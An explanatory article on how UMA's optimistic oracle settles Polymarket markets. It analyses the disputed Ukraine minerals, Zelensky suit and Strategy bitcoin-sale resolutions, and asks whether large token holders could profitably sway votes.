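# The UMA optimistic oracle and disputed Polymarket resolutions

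## How UMA settles a Polymarket market

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade shares in the answers to questions about the future, such as who will win an election or whether two countries will sign an agreement by a given date. Its international platform runs on Polygon, a public blockchain, where programs called smart contracts hold traders' money and pay the winners. For questions about events, Polymarket takes the answer from UMA, a separate system in which anyone may challenge a proposed answer and holders of the UMA crypto-token vote on answers that remain contested. Few questions reach a vote; UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) put the share of disputed proposals at about 1.3%. Disputed questions drew wide attention in 2025, when traders protested the answers recorded for markets on a Ukrainian minerals deal and Volodymyr Zelensky's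 suit.

A Polymarket share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses. Someone who thinks Yes has an 80% chance values a Yes share at 80 cents and expects to gain on average by buying it at 70. Buying like this pushes the price up and selling by doubters pushes it down, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Polymarket's older documentation, as quoted by the audit firm ChainSecurity, also said that prices "reflect what traders think are the odds of future events".

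That reading depends on the shares paying out in line with what happened, but a smart contract can only check balances and transactions on its own blockchain. A system that brings outside facts onto a blockchain is called an oracle. Most oracles deliver plainly objective data such as asset prices. According to UMA's *FAQs*, UMA also handles "intersubjective" data, meaning facts that may not be purely objective but that informed observers can publicly check and widely agree on. One of its examples is whether Donald Trump said "Tesla" in a debate. The definition depends on that agreement, but in the hard cases informed observers disagree about the same evidence.

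Some Polymarket markets don't use UMA. "Up or down" markets, which ask whether an asset's price will rise or fall over a short window, use averaged prices from another oracle, Chainlink. Under Polymarket's stated rule, Up wins if the average at the end equals or exceeds the average at the start, so the prices alone decide the result. UMA also has no role in the separate exchange that Polymarket opened to Americans at the end of 2025 after buying QCEX, a licensed derivatives exchange. Sweet (2026) reported in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* that executives describe that business as walled off from the international platform.

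### From proposal to payout

Every market that UMA settles has written resolution rules that specify the source of the answer, the end date and how to treat edge cases. These rules, rather than the market's title, determine how it resolves. For example, the rules for a hypothetical market on whether a company will release a product by 30 June might name the company's announcements as the source but leave open whether a release to a few hundred testers counts.

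UMA's procedure is an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects in time. On 1 July a proposer submits "Yes" and puts up a bond, typically $750 in Polymarket's dollar token. If nobody objects during the two-hour challenge period that follows, the answer stands, holders of Yes shares can redeem them for $1 each, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward. A proposer whose wrong answer is challenged loses the whole bond. So does one who proposes too early, even if the answer later turns out to be right.

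Suppose a trader thinks the tester release does not count, and disputes the proposal within the two hours by posting a matching $750. The dispute cancels the first proposal's effect on the market and opens a second round, rather than sending the market straight to a vote. This round has a new proposal, a new bond and another two-hour window. If nobody challenges the second proposal, the market resolves on that answer, possibly the same day. The extra round prevents one objector from holding up everybody's money for days with a single $750 bond.

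The first two bonds remain locked in the meantime. According to a July 2026 review of UMA's newest contract by OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits smart contracts, the first disputed request still goes to UMA's voters, but their verdict applies only to that superseded round, so in practice it decides only what happens to the bonds. If the voters side with the challenger, the challenger recovers $750 and takes half of the proposer's bond, $375 at the usual size. If they side with the proposer, the challenger loses the $750. The market follows the latest round, so the voters could in principle uphold the first answer after the market had already paid out on the opposite one. OpenZeppelin describes this behavior as intended and carried over from the older contracts.

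If someone challenges the second proposal, the market goes to the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM), a vote of UMA token holders. By then, four people may have put up a total of $3,000. For 24 to 48 hours, anyone can post evidence and arguments in UMA's Discord chat channels. The vote then takes about 48 hours. Polymarket says the whole dispute takes four to six days. Trading continues until the market resolves, so share prices during the dispute also reflect guesses about the vote.

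### The vote

To vote, a holder must stake UMA tokens by locking them in the voting contract. There is no minimum stake, and voting power is proportional to the amount staked. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, holders can stake as late as the end of the voting phase and still take part in that vote. A holder who asks to withdraw tokens must wait seven days, and cannot vote with them or earn rewards on them during that time.

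Voters on a Yes-or-No market have four choices: No, Yes, "unknown or 50-50", and "too early". A 50-50 result pays $0.50 per share. "Too early", which UMA labels P4, means the proposal was made too soon. UMA gives the example of a proposal that names the Eagles as Super Bowl winners five minutes before the game ends. The correct vote is P4 even if the Eagles go on to win. A P4 result triggers no payout to traders, and the question goes back for another proposal.

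The ballot has two 24-hour phases. In the commit phase, each voter submits a hash, a code computed from the vote that hides its content but binds the voter to it. In the reveal phase, voters disclose their votes and the contract checks them against the hashes. A voter who commits but does not reveal is treated as not having voted.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* sets out two tests that a result must pass. At least 5 million UMA must vote, a minimum that UMA calls the "God Awful Threshold", and at least 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. The second test is much harder to meet because staked tokens that don't vote count against the leading answer as much as tokens that vote for another one. Before the current system began in 2023, some 18 to 20 million UMA took part in an average vote. With 20 million staked, 13 million would have to back the same answer. The 5 million minimum matters only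 if the total stake falls below about 7.7 million. The 65% rule is also stricter than the one OpenZeppelin (2022) described in its audit before the system launched, which required a quorum and more than half of the votes.

If a vote misses either threshold, it rolls into the next 48-hour round. After four rolls, or about eight days of failed voting, the request can be deleted, a rule UMA intended mainly for spam. The four to six days given in Polymarket's documentation is therefore an estimate, and resolution can take longer. UMA also has an emergency procedure, intended for a breakdown of the voting system itself, that lets a bonded proposal bypass the ordinary vote.

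After a vote succeeds, the protocol slashes every staker who voted for a losing answer or did not vote, taking 0.1% of their stake. It divides the proceeds among the stakers who voted with the majority, in proportion to their stakes. If 20 million UMA are staked and 16 million back the winning answer, the holders of the other 4 million lose 4,000 UMA in all, and each winner gains 0.025% of their stake. A person with 10,000 UMA staked would gain 2.5 UMA by voting with the majority and lose 10 UMA by voting against it or not voting. Since at least 65% of the stake must agree, the gain can never exceed about 0.054% of a voter's stake, roughly half the penalty.

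These sums are small next to the yield on staking, which UMA puts at about 17% a year and pays whether or not the holder votes well. UMA set the penalty so that a staker who missed every vote would gain roughly nothing over the year. At 0.1% per missed vote, a staker would have to miss about 157 votes a year to cancel out a 17% yield. Slashing on this scale punishes habitual neglect but does little to deter a single deliberate false vote.

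### Why voters look to the majority

The system defines the correct answer as the one that enough staked tokens support, and nothing in it compares that answer with the facts. UMA's documentation describes "no single source of truth", only a consensus of participants acting in their own interest. The design is based on the Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. People who must give the same answer without conferring tend to choose whichever one stands out, because they expect the others to choose it too. UMA assumes that for most questions about the world, the answer that stands out is the true one.

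Let *q* be a voter's estimate of the chance that the majority will choose Yes, *g* the gain from being in the majority, and *s* the penalty for being outside it. Voting Yes has an expected value of *qg* − (1 − *q*)*s*, and voting No has (1 − *q*)*g* − *qs*. The difference is (2*q* − 1)(*g* + *s*), so Yes has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above one half. The voter's own opinion of what happened matters only through its effect on *q*. Someone who is 90% sure that the product was released, but thinks it 70% likely that the majority will vote No, does better by voting No.

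This causes no trouble on an easy question, since a voter who knows that the Eagles won also knows that everyone else knows it. On a question like the tester release, the correct answer may differ from the one voters expect others to choose. Voters then try to guess what the others will rely on, which might be the literal wording, the common-sense meaning, the mood on Discord or a statement from Polymarket. UMA argues that people who do not collude are most likely to agree on the truth, and that secret ballots stop them from copying one another. But the debate before the vote is public, and voters can announce there how they intend to vote.

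UMA concedes that the 0.1% slashing penalties are small and says that "the real security" comes from the value of the token. If voters pushed through a false answer, confidence in UMA would collapse, and so would the value of their stake. The seven-day wait exists to stop them from selling first. But UMA's documentation says the token would "probably" not fall all the way to zero after a successful attack, because markets are not fully efficient. The deterrent is also weaker when a market's rules are ambiguous, since a debatable reading adopted by 65% of the stake might not alarm the token's buyers. The *FAQs* overstate how many tokens a few large holders would need to control a vote. They say 65% of all UMA tokens, but the rule counts only staked tokens.

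### What a clarification can do

Polymarket can intervene in the argument over the testers by publishing a clarification after trading has begun, under the heading "Additional context". Anyone can request one on Polymarket's Discord server. Polymarket restricts clarifications to unforeseen circumstances and says that they "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". It publishes each one on the blockchain, and since May 2025 UMA has displayed them in its voting application so every voter sees the same text.

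Clarifications have little formal force. Polymarket's documentation says that voters "should" consider them, but nothing compels voters to do so. The newest contracts add each clarification to a permanent list of updates attached to the market, but OpenZeppelin notes that these updates are informational and do not change the value that the oracle adjudicates. No code checks whether a clarification keeps to the question's original intent. That is a matter of judgement, and if traders and Polymarket disagree about it, only the same DVM vote can decide.

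In practice, a clarification probably influences the vote more than its legal form suggests. An official statement displayed beside the ballot is a highly conspicuous signal to a voter trying to guess how other token holders will vote. If Polymarket wrote that a release to testers does not count, a voter who privately disagreed would still have reason to expect a majority for No.

### Who may propose

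Until 2025, anyone who posted the bond could propose an answer. On 29 July, Poettcker (2025) asked UMA's token holders to approve a modified oracle for Polymarket (*Approve new ManagedOptimisticOracleV2 Deployment*). It would give Polymarket direct control over the bond size, the length of the challenge period and who could propose. Upgrading the contract would require signatures from both Polymarket and Risk Labs, which develops UMA. The measure passed on 6 August, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

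UMA's reason was that novices kept proposing wrong or premature answers. Some did so at the urging of others, who then disputed the proposal and collected their share of the bond. The first approved list held 37 addresses, each with at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95%. UMA reported that these addresses had made 96% of all proposals in that period, with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The excluded proposers had therefore made about two thirds of the mistakes, with 4% of the proposals.

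Enforcement began on 5 September 2025. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month compared with August. Comparing two months is weak evidence by itself because the mix of markets also changes, but the 59% drop is close to what would be expected from the earlier error rates. UMA soon loosened the entry requirement to five proposals in six months, still with 95% accuracy, and by November the list had grown to 177 addresses. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, the same standard applies now, subject to the discretion of Risk Labs, which also removes proposers who time their submissions by watching other people's pending transactions.

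Polymarket chooses which markets use the list, and anyone can still dispute a proposal. The reform reduced careless proposals, which are most common in simple markets such as those on sports scores. It helps much less in a market like the one on the product release, where an experienced proposer and challenger can both read the rules carefully and still disagree.

### Protocol V2 and its trusted operators

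Polymarket planned to move new markets to a rebuilt set of contracts, Protocol V2, in November 2026, and the system is now running. Late that month, Polymarket's list of contracts on Polygon included both the V2 modules and the older ones. It also listed OracleAggregator, a component that receives results and passes them to each market. Substreams, a service for blockchain developers, also publishes a tool that reads resolutions from both systems. Markets of both kinds were still in use, and neither source shows that every new market has switched to V2.

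A UMA-owned contract, OOReporter, now connects Polymarket's markets to the oracle, but the proposal, challenge and vote look the same to traders as before. OpenZeppelin audited the contract between 21 and 27 July 2026 and found no critical or high-severity flaws. Its audit also listed the people the arrangement relies on.

| Role | Holder | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of OOReporter | UMA | Decides who may register and open requests, withdraws funds, authorises upgrades |
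| Oracle initializer | UMA's team | Opens and reopens requests; sets the reward, bond and challenge period |
| Requester | Polymarket | Registers each market's rules and forwards clarifications |
| Request manager | Polymarket, under the 2025 proposal | Changes the bond, challenge period or list of proposers for a single market |
| Resolver | A trusted operator | Settles each request; no answer counts until it does |
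| Administrator or arbitrator | Polymarket | Can resolve a market directly, without UMA |

After the two-hour window closes, the answer becomes final only when someone with the resolver's key settles it. Polymarket's developer changelog provides for proposals that are still under review after their window has closed. If the resolver never acts, or if a question keeps coming back as "too early", nothing on the blockchain limits how long a market can stay unresolved.

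The power to resolve a market directly is in tension with UMA's description of the DVM as "the final arbiter". OpenZeppelin describes this power as a backstop for markets that get stuck, and the older contracts that Substreams tracks also allow emergency resolution. But the audit covered UMA's side of the connection and not Polymarket's payout code. It also assumed that every operator is honest and competent, and excluded problems that would arise only if one of them acted in bad faith. A trader in a V2 market therefore relies on the token holders to answer contested questions, and on UMA's and Polymarket's staff to carry out those answers.

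## Three disputed resolutions and what the rules required

A contested resolution can go wrong in different ways, though traders who lose money on one tend to call it manipulation. Token holders may record an answer that contradicts plain facts. The rules may depend on an undefined word, leaving voters to choose between two defensible readings. Or everyone may agree about what happened but disagree about which text governs, because Polymarket published a clarification after people had bet. These problems also need different remedies. More careful voting would prevent a factual error, for example, but it would not settle what counts as a suit. The markets on the Ukrainian minerals deal, Zelensky's suit and a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy each illustrate one of these problems, though none is a pure case.

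### The minerals deal

In early 2025 the United States and Ukraine were negotiating over American access to Ukraine's minerals, which Donald Trump wanted in return for wartime aid. A Polymarket market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. The rules, as the market explorer Struct reproduces them, required the two countries to "agree to any deal" between 2 February and 31 March that explicitly involved Ukrainian rare earth elements. An announced deal counted even if it never took effect. The resolution source was official information from the two governments.

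The price of Yes jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the governments had reached no official agreement, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. The price jumped because the oracle's token holders voted to uphold a proposed Yes resolution that others had challenged. The market had six days left, so a voter who saw no agreement should have chosen "too early" rather than No. Polymarket had said in a clarification that no mutual agreement existed yet and that it was too early to resolve the market, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

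The case for Yes rested on the events of late February. On 26 February Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, confirmed that the two sides had reached the final version of an agreement, according to MNI's newswire bulletin *UKRAINE*. ABC News also reported that they had agreed terms, according to a summary by the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney. The rules required agreement rather than a signature, and an announcement qualified, so a literal reader could say that the conditions for Yes had been met for a month.

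But Shmyhal said in the same statement that Ukraine would not sign without security guarantees. The negotiators had settled a text, but Ukraine had not yet consented to it. Zelensky went to Washington on 28 February and left without signing. Traders evidently did not think the February news had met the rules, because anyone who did could have bought Yes at 9 cents in late March and waited for it to pay a dollar. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the market as its opening example of a settlement failure and concludes that no qualifying agreement had occurred.

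The governments signed on 30 April 2025, a month after the first market's deadline and too late to justify its answer. By then Polymarket had opened a second market, whose rules, also on Struct, required the countries to "enact or sign" a deal by the end of April. They defined "enacted" as officially signed or formally adopted by both parties. Accrue's *Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before May?* shows that this market ended at 100% Yes. The new rules dropped the loose verb "agree", on which the whole argument for Yes in the first market had depended.

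After the March vote, traders on X accused a single large holder of casting 5 million UMA, about 25% of the vote, from three accounts. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* named a holder, BornTooLate.eth, with a smaller stake of just over 1.3 million UMA. The competing explanation was that UMA's regular voters expected Yes to win and ignored the clarification to collect the rewards and avoid slashing.

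Even if the larger figure is right, the holder could not have carried the vote alone, because other voters must have supplied at least 40 percentage points to reach the 65% threshold. CoinDesk also found that nobody appeared to have made much from the market, which would be odd if someone had captured the vote to win a bet. Both facts fit the explanation about regular voters better.

But the two accounts are compatible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, cites the case as an example of how voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. Because ballots were secret, large holders could do that only by announcing their preference in the public debate. If a few did so, smaller voters had a reason to follow them whatever they thought of the negotiations. No published evidence shows how many voters reasoned this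 way and how many sincerely believed that the February announcement was enough.

Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but it refused refunds because, it said, this was not a "market failure". The oracle had followed its procedure and the contracts had paid out on the result, so nothing had malfunctioned technically. Holders of No shares nonetheless went unpaid in a market where, on Polymarket's own reading, the conditions for Yes had not been met. The company promised better systems and monitoring.

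### Zelensky's suit

Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion. At the Oval Office meeting of 28 February 2025, a reporter asked why he was not wearing a suit, and he replied that he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. Polymarket opened a series of markets on whether he would wear a suit, and the rules for the early ones did not define "suit".

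The resolution source did change. For a market covering the first week of March, it was publicly available images or video of Zelensky wearing a suit, according to Struct, so voters had to judge the clothes for themselves. The disputed market ran from 22 May to 30 June, and its rules on Struct required a photograph or video of him "wearing a suit", taken and released within that period. Its source was "a consensus of credible reporting". On the natural reading of that phrase, voters had to find out what journalists had called the clothes rather than rely on their own judgment.

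On 24 June Zelensky came to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reported that most outlets covering the event said he wore a suit. The jacket and trousers appeared to be the same fabric, though Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* described the shape as less traditional than classic Western tailoring. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* noted that a community-run Polymarket account also posted that he was "in a suit".

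Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, argued for Yes on Discord, saying that the criteria depended on whether the media believed it was a suit, and that the media overwhelmingly did. Opponents answered that the jacket was too stylised and that there was no tie. They also argued that the outfit was no more a suit than the similar one Zelensky wore in May, after which an earlier market with the same wording had resolved No. That market covered 17 April to 31 May and drew about $2 million in volume according to Struct.

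A previous ruling on nearly the same clothes matters in this system because it is an obvious guide to how others will vote. Traders who bought No in June could also say that they had relied on it. But the test was how the press described the outfit, and journalists can describe similar outfits differently on different occasions, so the May result shows at most that reporters had not agreed in May. To win on the rules, the No side had to argue that the June coverage fell short of a consensus. It could argue this because the rules did not specify which outlets were credible, how many of them made a consensus, or whether a passing phrase in a caption counted as reporting that the garment was a suit.

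According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the first answer, on 1 July, was Yes. After a challenge and further disputes, the market finally resolved No on 8 July. The article also quotes a menswear expert consulted by Wired, who said that Zelenskyy's outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

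Press reports usually put the volume at about $237 million. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* shows $242 million and Struct $275 million, probably because they count trades differently. In the days after the summit, DL News put the volume at just over $14 million, so on the $242 million count, about 94% of the trading took place after Zelensky had appeared in the disputed clothes. People were betting on how the oracle would rule by the last six days, which accounted for more than 57% of the volume, according to The Defiant.

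Losing traders alleged that large UMA holders had rigged the answer. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that token holders want their tokens to gain value, which wouldn't happen if the system were broken or manipulated. The Defiant also reported that there was no proof of manipulation. Lambur's reply addresses the charge of corruption, but not the milder complaint that honest voters applied their own idea of a suit, or copied the May ruling, when the rules required them to consult the press.

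Polymarket seems to have learned something from the dispute. A later market on Zelensky's next meeting with Trump specified a "Western-style suit and tie", according to Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*. The June outfit would clearly not have qualified under that wording because it had no tie.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether Strategy would sell any by a given date. Under the rules, a market would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 PM Eastern time on the date in the title. The primary source was information from the company and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as backup.

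On 1 June 2026 Strategy disclosed in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, for about $2.5 million. The sale was a tiny part of its holdings of more than 840,000 bitcoin, but it came before the deadline of the 31 May market, which was still open for trading. The fullest account of what followed comes from Galaxy (2026), an investment firm that disclosed holding Yes shares, so its judgements need more caution than its chronology. The price of Yes rose from 10% to about 80%. One trader bought some 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents, spending more than half a million dollars, believing this was free money.

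At 1 PM Eastern time, Polymarket published a clarification saying that no information from the company, the blockchain or credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell below 1 cent within seconds. A proposer then submitted No, and someone disputed it. A second No proposal was also disputed, and the question went to the token holders. On 3 June, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

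Both sides agreed that the sale had happened in May. The Yes side argued that the rules set a deadline for selling but not for disclosing the sale, and that the company's own filing, the source the rules named, gave the dates. The No side replied that no evidence available by the end of 31 May could have supported a Yes resolution. This argument has some merit, because a market that waits for later disclosures may have to wait indefinitely, and a cut-off for evidence is normal in a contract.

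This contract had no such condition. The rules of the suit market a year earlier had required images both "taken and released" within the period, so Polymarket knew how to write one, but nothing similar appears in the text that Galaxy quotes from the Strategy rules. Some traders also pointed to the June and December markets in the same series, which resolved Yes without a dispute. That is weaker support than it looks, because the filing of 1 June came before both deadlines and would have satisfied either reading.

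Clarifications are uncommon and not suspicious in themselves. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 across 185,550 Polymarket questions, so at most about one question in 120 received one. Of the 1,711 cases in which Nechepurenko could match a clarification to an oracle request, 83% came after the request but before the first proposed answer. The Strategy clarification also came in that window, but it stood out because the deadline had passed, the filing was public and people had just bet heavily on it. Nechepurenko's data cannot show how often that happens, because they don't record when the facts behind a question became known.

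The 98.6% is therefore poor evidence that No was the right reading of the original rules. A trader quoted by The Block, who claimed to have lost $500,000, said UMA's voters were "forced to ratify" the result, however ridiculous they found it, because Polymarket had written it into the rules. Galaxy says that voters have never overturned a clarification, but by Polymarket's own admission they did so in the minerals vote. At the time of that vote, UMA did not yet display clarifications beside the ballot. This may have made Polymarket's easier to ignore, though two cases are too few to show it.

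Reported trading volumes vary widely. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) gave more than $60 million while the vote was pending, Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* gave about $150 million, and Galaxy gave $301 million on 3 June. Volume is a running total and trading continued throughout the dispute, so these figures were most likely recorded at different times. Galaxy's count of shares is a better guide to the stakes. The top ten holders on each side had about 120 million. Even if that figure combines the two sides, one of them held at least 60 million shares, and the vote decided whether each share was worth a dollar or nothing.

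Two holders of Yes shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued on 3 July 2026 in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. The defendants include two companies that do business as Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and its marketing chief Matthew Modabber. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), the plaintiffs allege breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment, and deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law. They want the $1 a share they would have received if the market had resolved Yes. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) adds that they also seek triple damages and an injunction. Polymarket had not responded publicly when the suit was first reported, and by early December 2026 no outlet had reported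 a ruling.

### The refund of 2024

Polymarket has compensated traders after a UMA vote at least once. In June 2024 it ran a market on whether "a preponderance of evidence" suggested that Barron Trump, Donald Trump's youngest son, had helped create a crypto token called DJT. Pirate Wires had reported his involvement based on private conversations. Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive who said he was part of the token's team, made the same claim. The Trump campaign's spokespeople never commented. UMA's voters overwhelmingly chose No. Lambur defended them in DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*, calling No "the least bad answer in a difficult situation".

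Two days later, Polymarket publicly disagreed with the resolution and promised a "near-term solution" to protect the integrity of the market. It then paid refunds but left the No resolution in place because, as Galaxy explains, it could not reverse the resolution once UMA had finalised it.

In 2024 Polymarket compensated traders over a judgement call about unclear evidence, but nine months later, in the minerals case, it refused to compensate them for an answer that contradicted its own published guidance. The first market had attracted a little over $1 million in bets and the second about $7 million in volume, so cost may have played a part, but Polymarket gave a different reason. Traders who lose money on a bad resolution have no rule to rely on and depend on Polymarket's discretion for compensation.

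### Which answers were wrong

Of the three markets, only the minerals market resolved wrongly under its own rules. The February announcement supports Yes only if a text that Ukraine's government refused to sign without further guarantees counts as a deal Ukraine had agreed to. Before the vote ended, Polymarket read the rules as favoring No, as did the traders who left Yes at 9 cents.

The suit market had no clear right answer, and a different panel of honest people could have ruled either way. A voter who applied the press test strictly would probably have chosen Yes. But the rules did not define "suit" or say how much agreement counted as "consensus," and a ruling on almost the same clothes supported No.

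The Strategy market is harder to classify because the correct answer depends on whether the clarification counts as part of the rules. Without it, the answer was Yes, and those were the rules in force when the company sold its bitcoin and when most of the Yes buyers of 1 June placed their bets. The clarification changed the answer to No, and the token holders applied the clarified rules correctly. But it did so by adding a requirement that the public learn of the sale by the deadline, which looks very much like a change to the question's intent, and Polymarket's own policy forbids such changes. The central question in Wood and Bush's lawsuit is whether Polymarket was entitled to add that requirement.

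## Whether large UMA holders can sway outcomes

Traders in the minerals and suit disputes accused large UMA holders of fixing the answers, but nobody proved it. UMA's documentation says that anyone can corrupt a blockchain oracle "for a price", but that UMA's incentives leave no profitable way to do so. It treats the system as secure as long as corrupting a vote would cost more than the profit from doing it.

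### The security argument

UMA and its defenders claim that controlling a vote costs more than an attacker could gain, that a false result would sharply lower the value of the UMA held by the voters who caused it, that slashing punishes dishonest votes, and that secret ballots prevent voters from coordinating.

The claim about cost is strongest when applied to an outsider. Forcing an answer through takes 65% of the staked tokens, and newly staked tokens raise the total. If other people have staked 20 million UMA, an outsider needs to stake about 37 million, which is 65% of the new total of 57 million. At 51 cents each, the price given in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), these tokens would cost about $19 million. The real cost would be higher, because buying around two fifths of all UMA in circulation would push up the price.

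A group that already owns 13 million of the 20 million staked tokens controls the vote without buying any more. An attacker could also bribe other holders, paying them only slightly more than they expect to lose by selling their votes. UMA lists bribery among the system's known issues.

The risk that an attack would lower the token's value is meant to deter these existing holders, though UMA acknowledges that the token would probably keep some of its value. Liu and colleagues add that the loss does not depend on how much an attacker can win in a particular market, and that it does not compensate the cheated traders. Honest holders also lose from the fall in price, without sharing in the attackers' winnings. According to Devor, the token's price had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak by May 2026, so each staked token now puts much less money at risk.

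Polymarket pointed to slashing in its reply to Devor, who was writing for Barron's. It said that penalties create "strong financial disincentives" against voting for a verifiably false answer, whatever bets the voter has. At the current rate of 0.1%, a voter with 200,000 UMA, or 1% of a 20-million stake, would lose about $100 by voting with the minority. A winning bet of a few hundred dollars would more than cover that loss. Slashing also applies only to the minority and to those who don't vote, so a majority that pushes through a false answer pays no penalty and collects the penalties of the honest voters who opposed it.

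UMA's ballots are secret only until voters reveal them. Anyone can then read the votes on the blockchain, so a briber can wait for proof before paying. Stocktwits' *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*, a promotional article, argues that a dishonest pact would collapse "because no one can confirm the pact", but that holds only before the votes are revealed.

Secret voting also doesn't stop voters from talking. One person told DL News that influencing a dispute meant building "momentum when it matters, when UMA votes". Devor describes a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said they had talked, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On the evening of 29 March, the price of Yes began climbing without any fresh news and peaked at 96.5%, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket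 then published a clarification that no consensus of credible reporting supported Yes. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No.

The large voter lost, so a tenth of the vote and a public announcement were not enough to decide the result. But the announcement raised the price of Yes shares, so anyone who had bought them beforehand could have sold at a profit regardless of how the vote ended. Devor does not report that this voter did so.

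The case also bears on UMA's assumption that honest voters will converge on the truth. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) calls the same assumption at Kleros, another blockchain arbitration system, "merely an assertion", and finds it far less plausible for both systems than it first appears. If the evidence has no obvious focal point, voters might choose what seems fair, but people in a dispute often disagree about what is fair. In the Trump-Xi market, Polymarket's statement became the focal point.

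### How much stake a market needs

The condition for an unprofitable attack is short. Let *G* be the most that an attacker could gain from a false result, *α* the share of the stake needed to control the vote, and *V* the dollar value of all the stake in that vote. An attack cannot pay if

*G* ≤ *αV*,

provided that the attackers lose all the stake they use. At UMA *α* is 0.65. Open interest is the right measure of *G* because it is the money that a false result could redirect. Trading volume would greatly exaggerate it.

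Suppose that holders have staked 20 million UMA, a round figure consistent with the March 2025 minerals vote, in which 5 million UMA reportedly made up about a quarter of the votes. At 51 cents per token, the total stake is worth $10.2 million, and the 65% needed to control the vote is worth $6.6 million. In the Strategy market, by Galaxy's count, the largest holders on at least one side held at least 60 million shares. Every Yes share has a matching No share, and $1 backs each pair, so open interest was at least $60 million, about nine times the value of the controlling stake. Even if every UMA token in circulation had been staked, 65% of them would have been worth only about $30 million.

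Open interest is a ceiling on attackers' profit, since they profit only on shares they own and have to pay for them. But they would not need to own many. Buying seven million shares at 5 cents and redeeming them at $1 would earn a profit of $6.65 million, enough to break the condition. The hard part would be buying that many at 5 cents without driving up the price.

The formula also overstates UMA's security, because winning voters forfeit nothing. They lose money only through a fall in the token's price. If a false result cut that price by 30%, holders of a controlling $6.6 million stake would lose about $2 million, so the attack would be profitable if they gained more than that.

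In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at Yale, Duke and Runlet Labs applied the condition to 3,029 Polymarket markets challenged before June 2026. For each market, they compared the open interest with UMA's stake at the time of the challenge, valuing the stake at the token's market price. In 24 markets, or 0.8%, the possible gain exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote.

This calculation does not show that anyone attacked those 24 markets or that the other 3,005 were safe. It assumes that attackers forfeit their whole stake, which UMA does not require. It also checks each market separately, although the same tokens can decide every dispute in a voting round. With the $6.6 million controlling stake above, ten markets with $1 million each in open interest would pass individually, but an attacker who captured all ten could gain up to $10 million.

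### The press analyses of May 2026

Three news organisations used public blockchain records to examine who votes. For Barron's, Devor took a random sample of 50 Polymarket markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months, and used an AI coding tool to query the data. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet, and those voters always voted the way they had bet.

Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that nothing prevents token holders from voting on bets in which they have a personal stake. Their analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. ReadOn's *Strange Judges*, another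 summary of the Journal article, puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 over the past year.

The gap between one in five and 36 out of 50 is too wide to be chance, since a random sample of 50 with 36 positives implies a true share between about 58% and 84%. The two newspapers probably matched voting wallets to trading accounts differently or set different minimums for the bets they counted. Conflicts of interest are clearly common, but their exact frequency is uncertain. Neither figure measures the share of voting power that conflicted voters held, and a voter with a Polymarket account may have no bet on the market in question.

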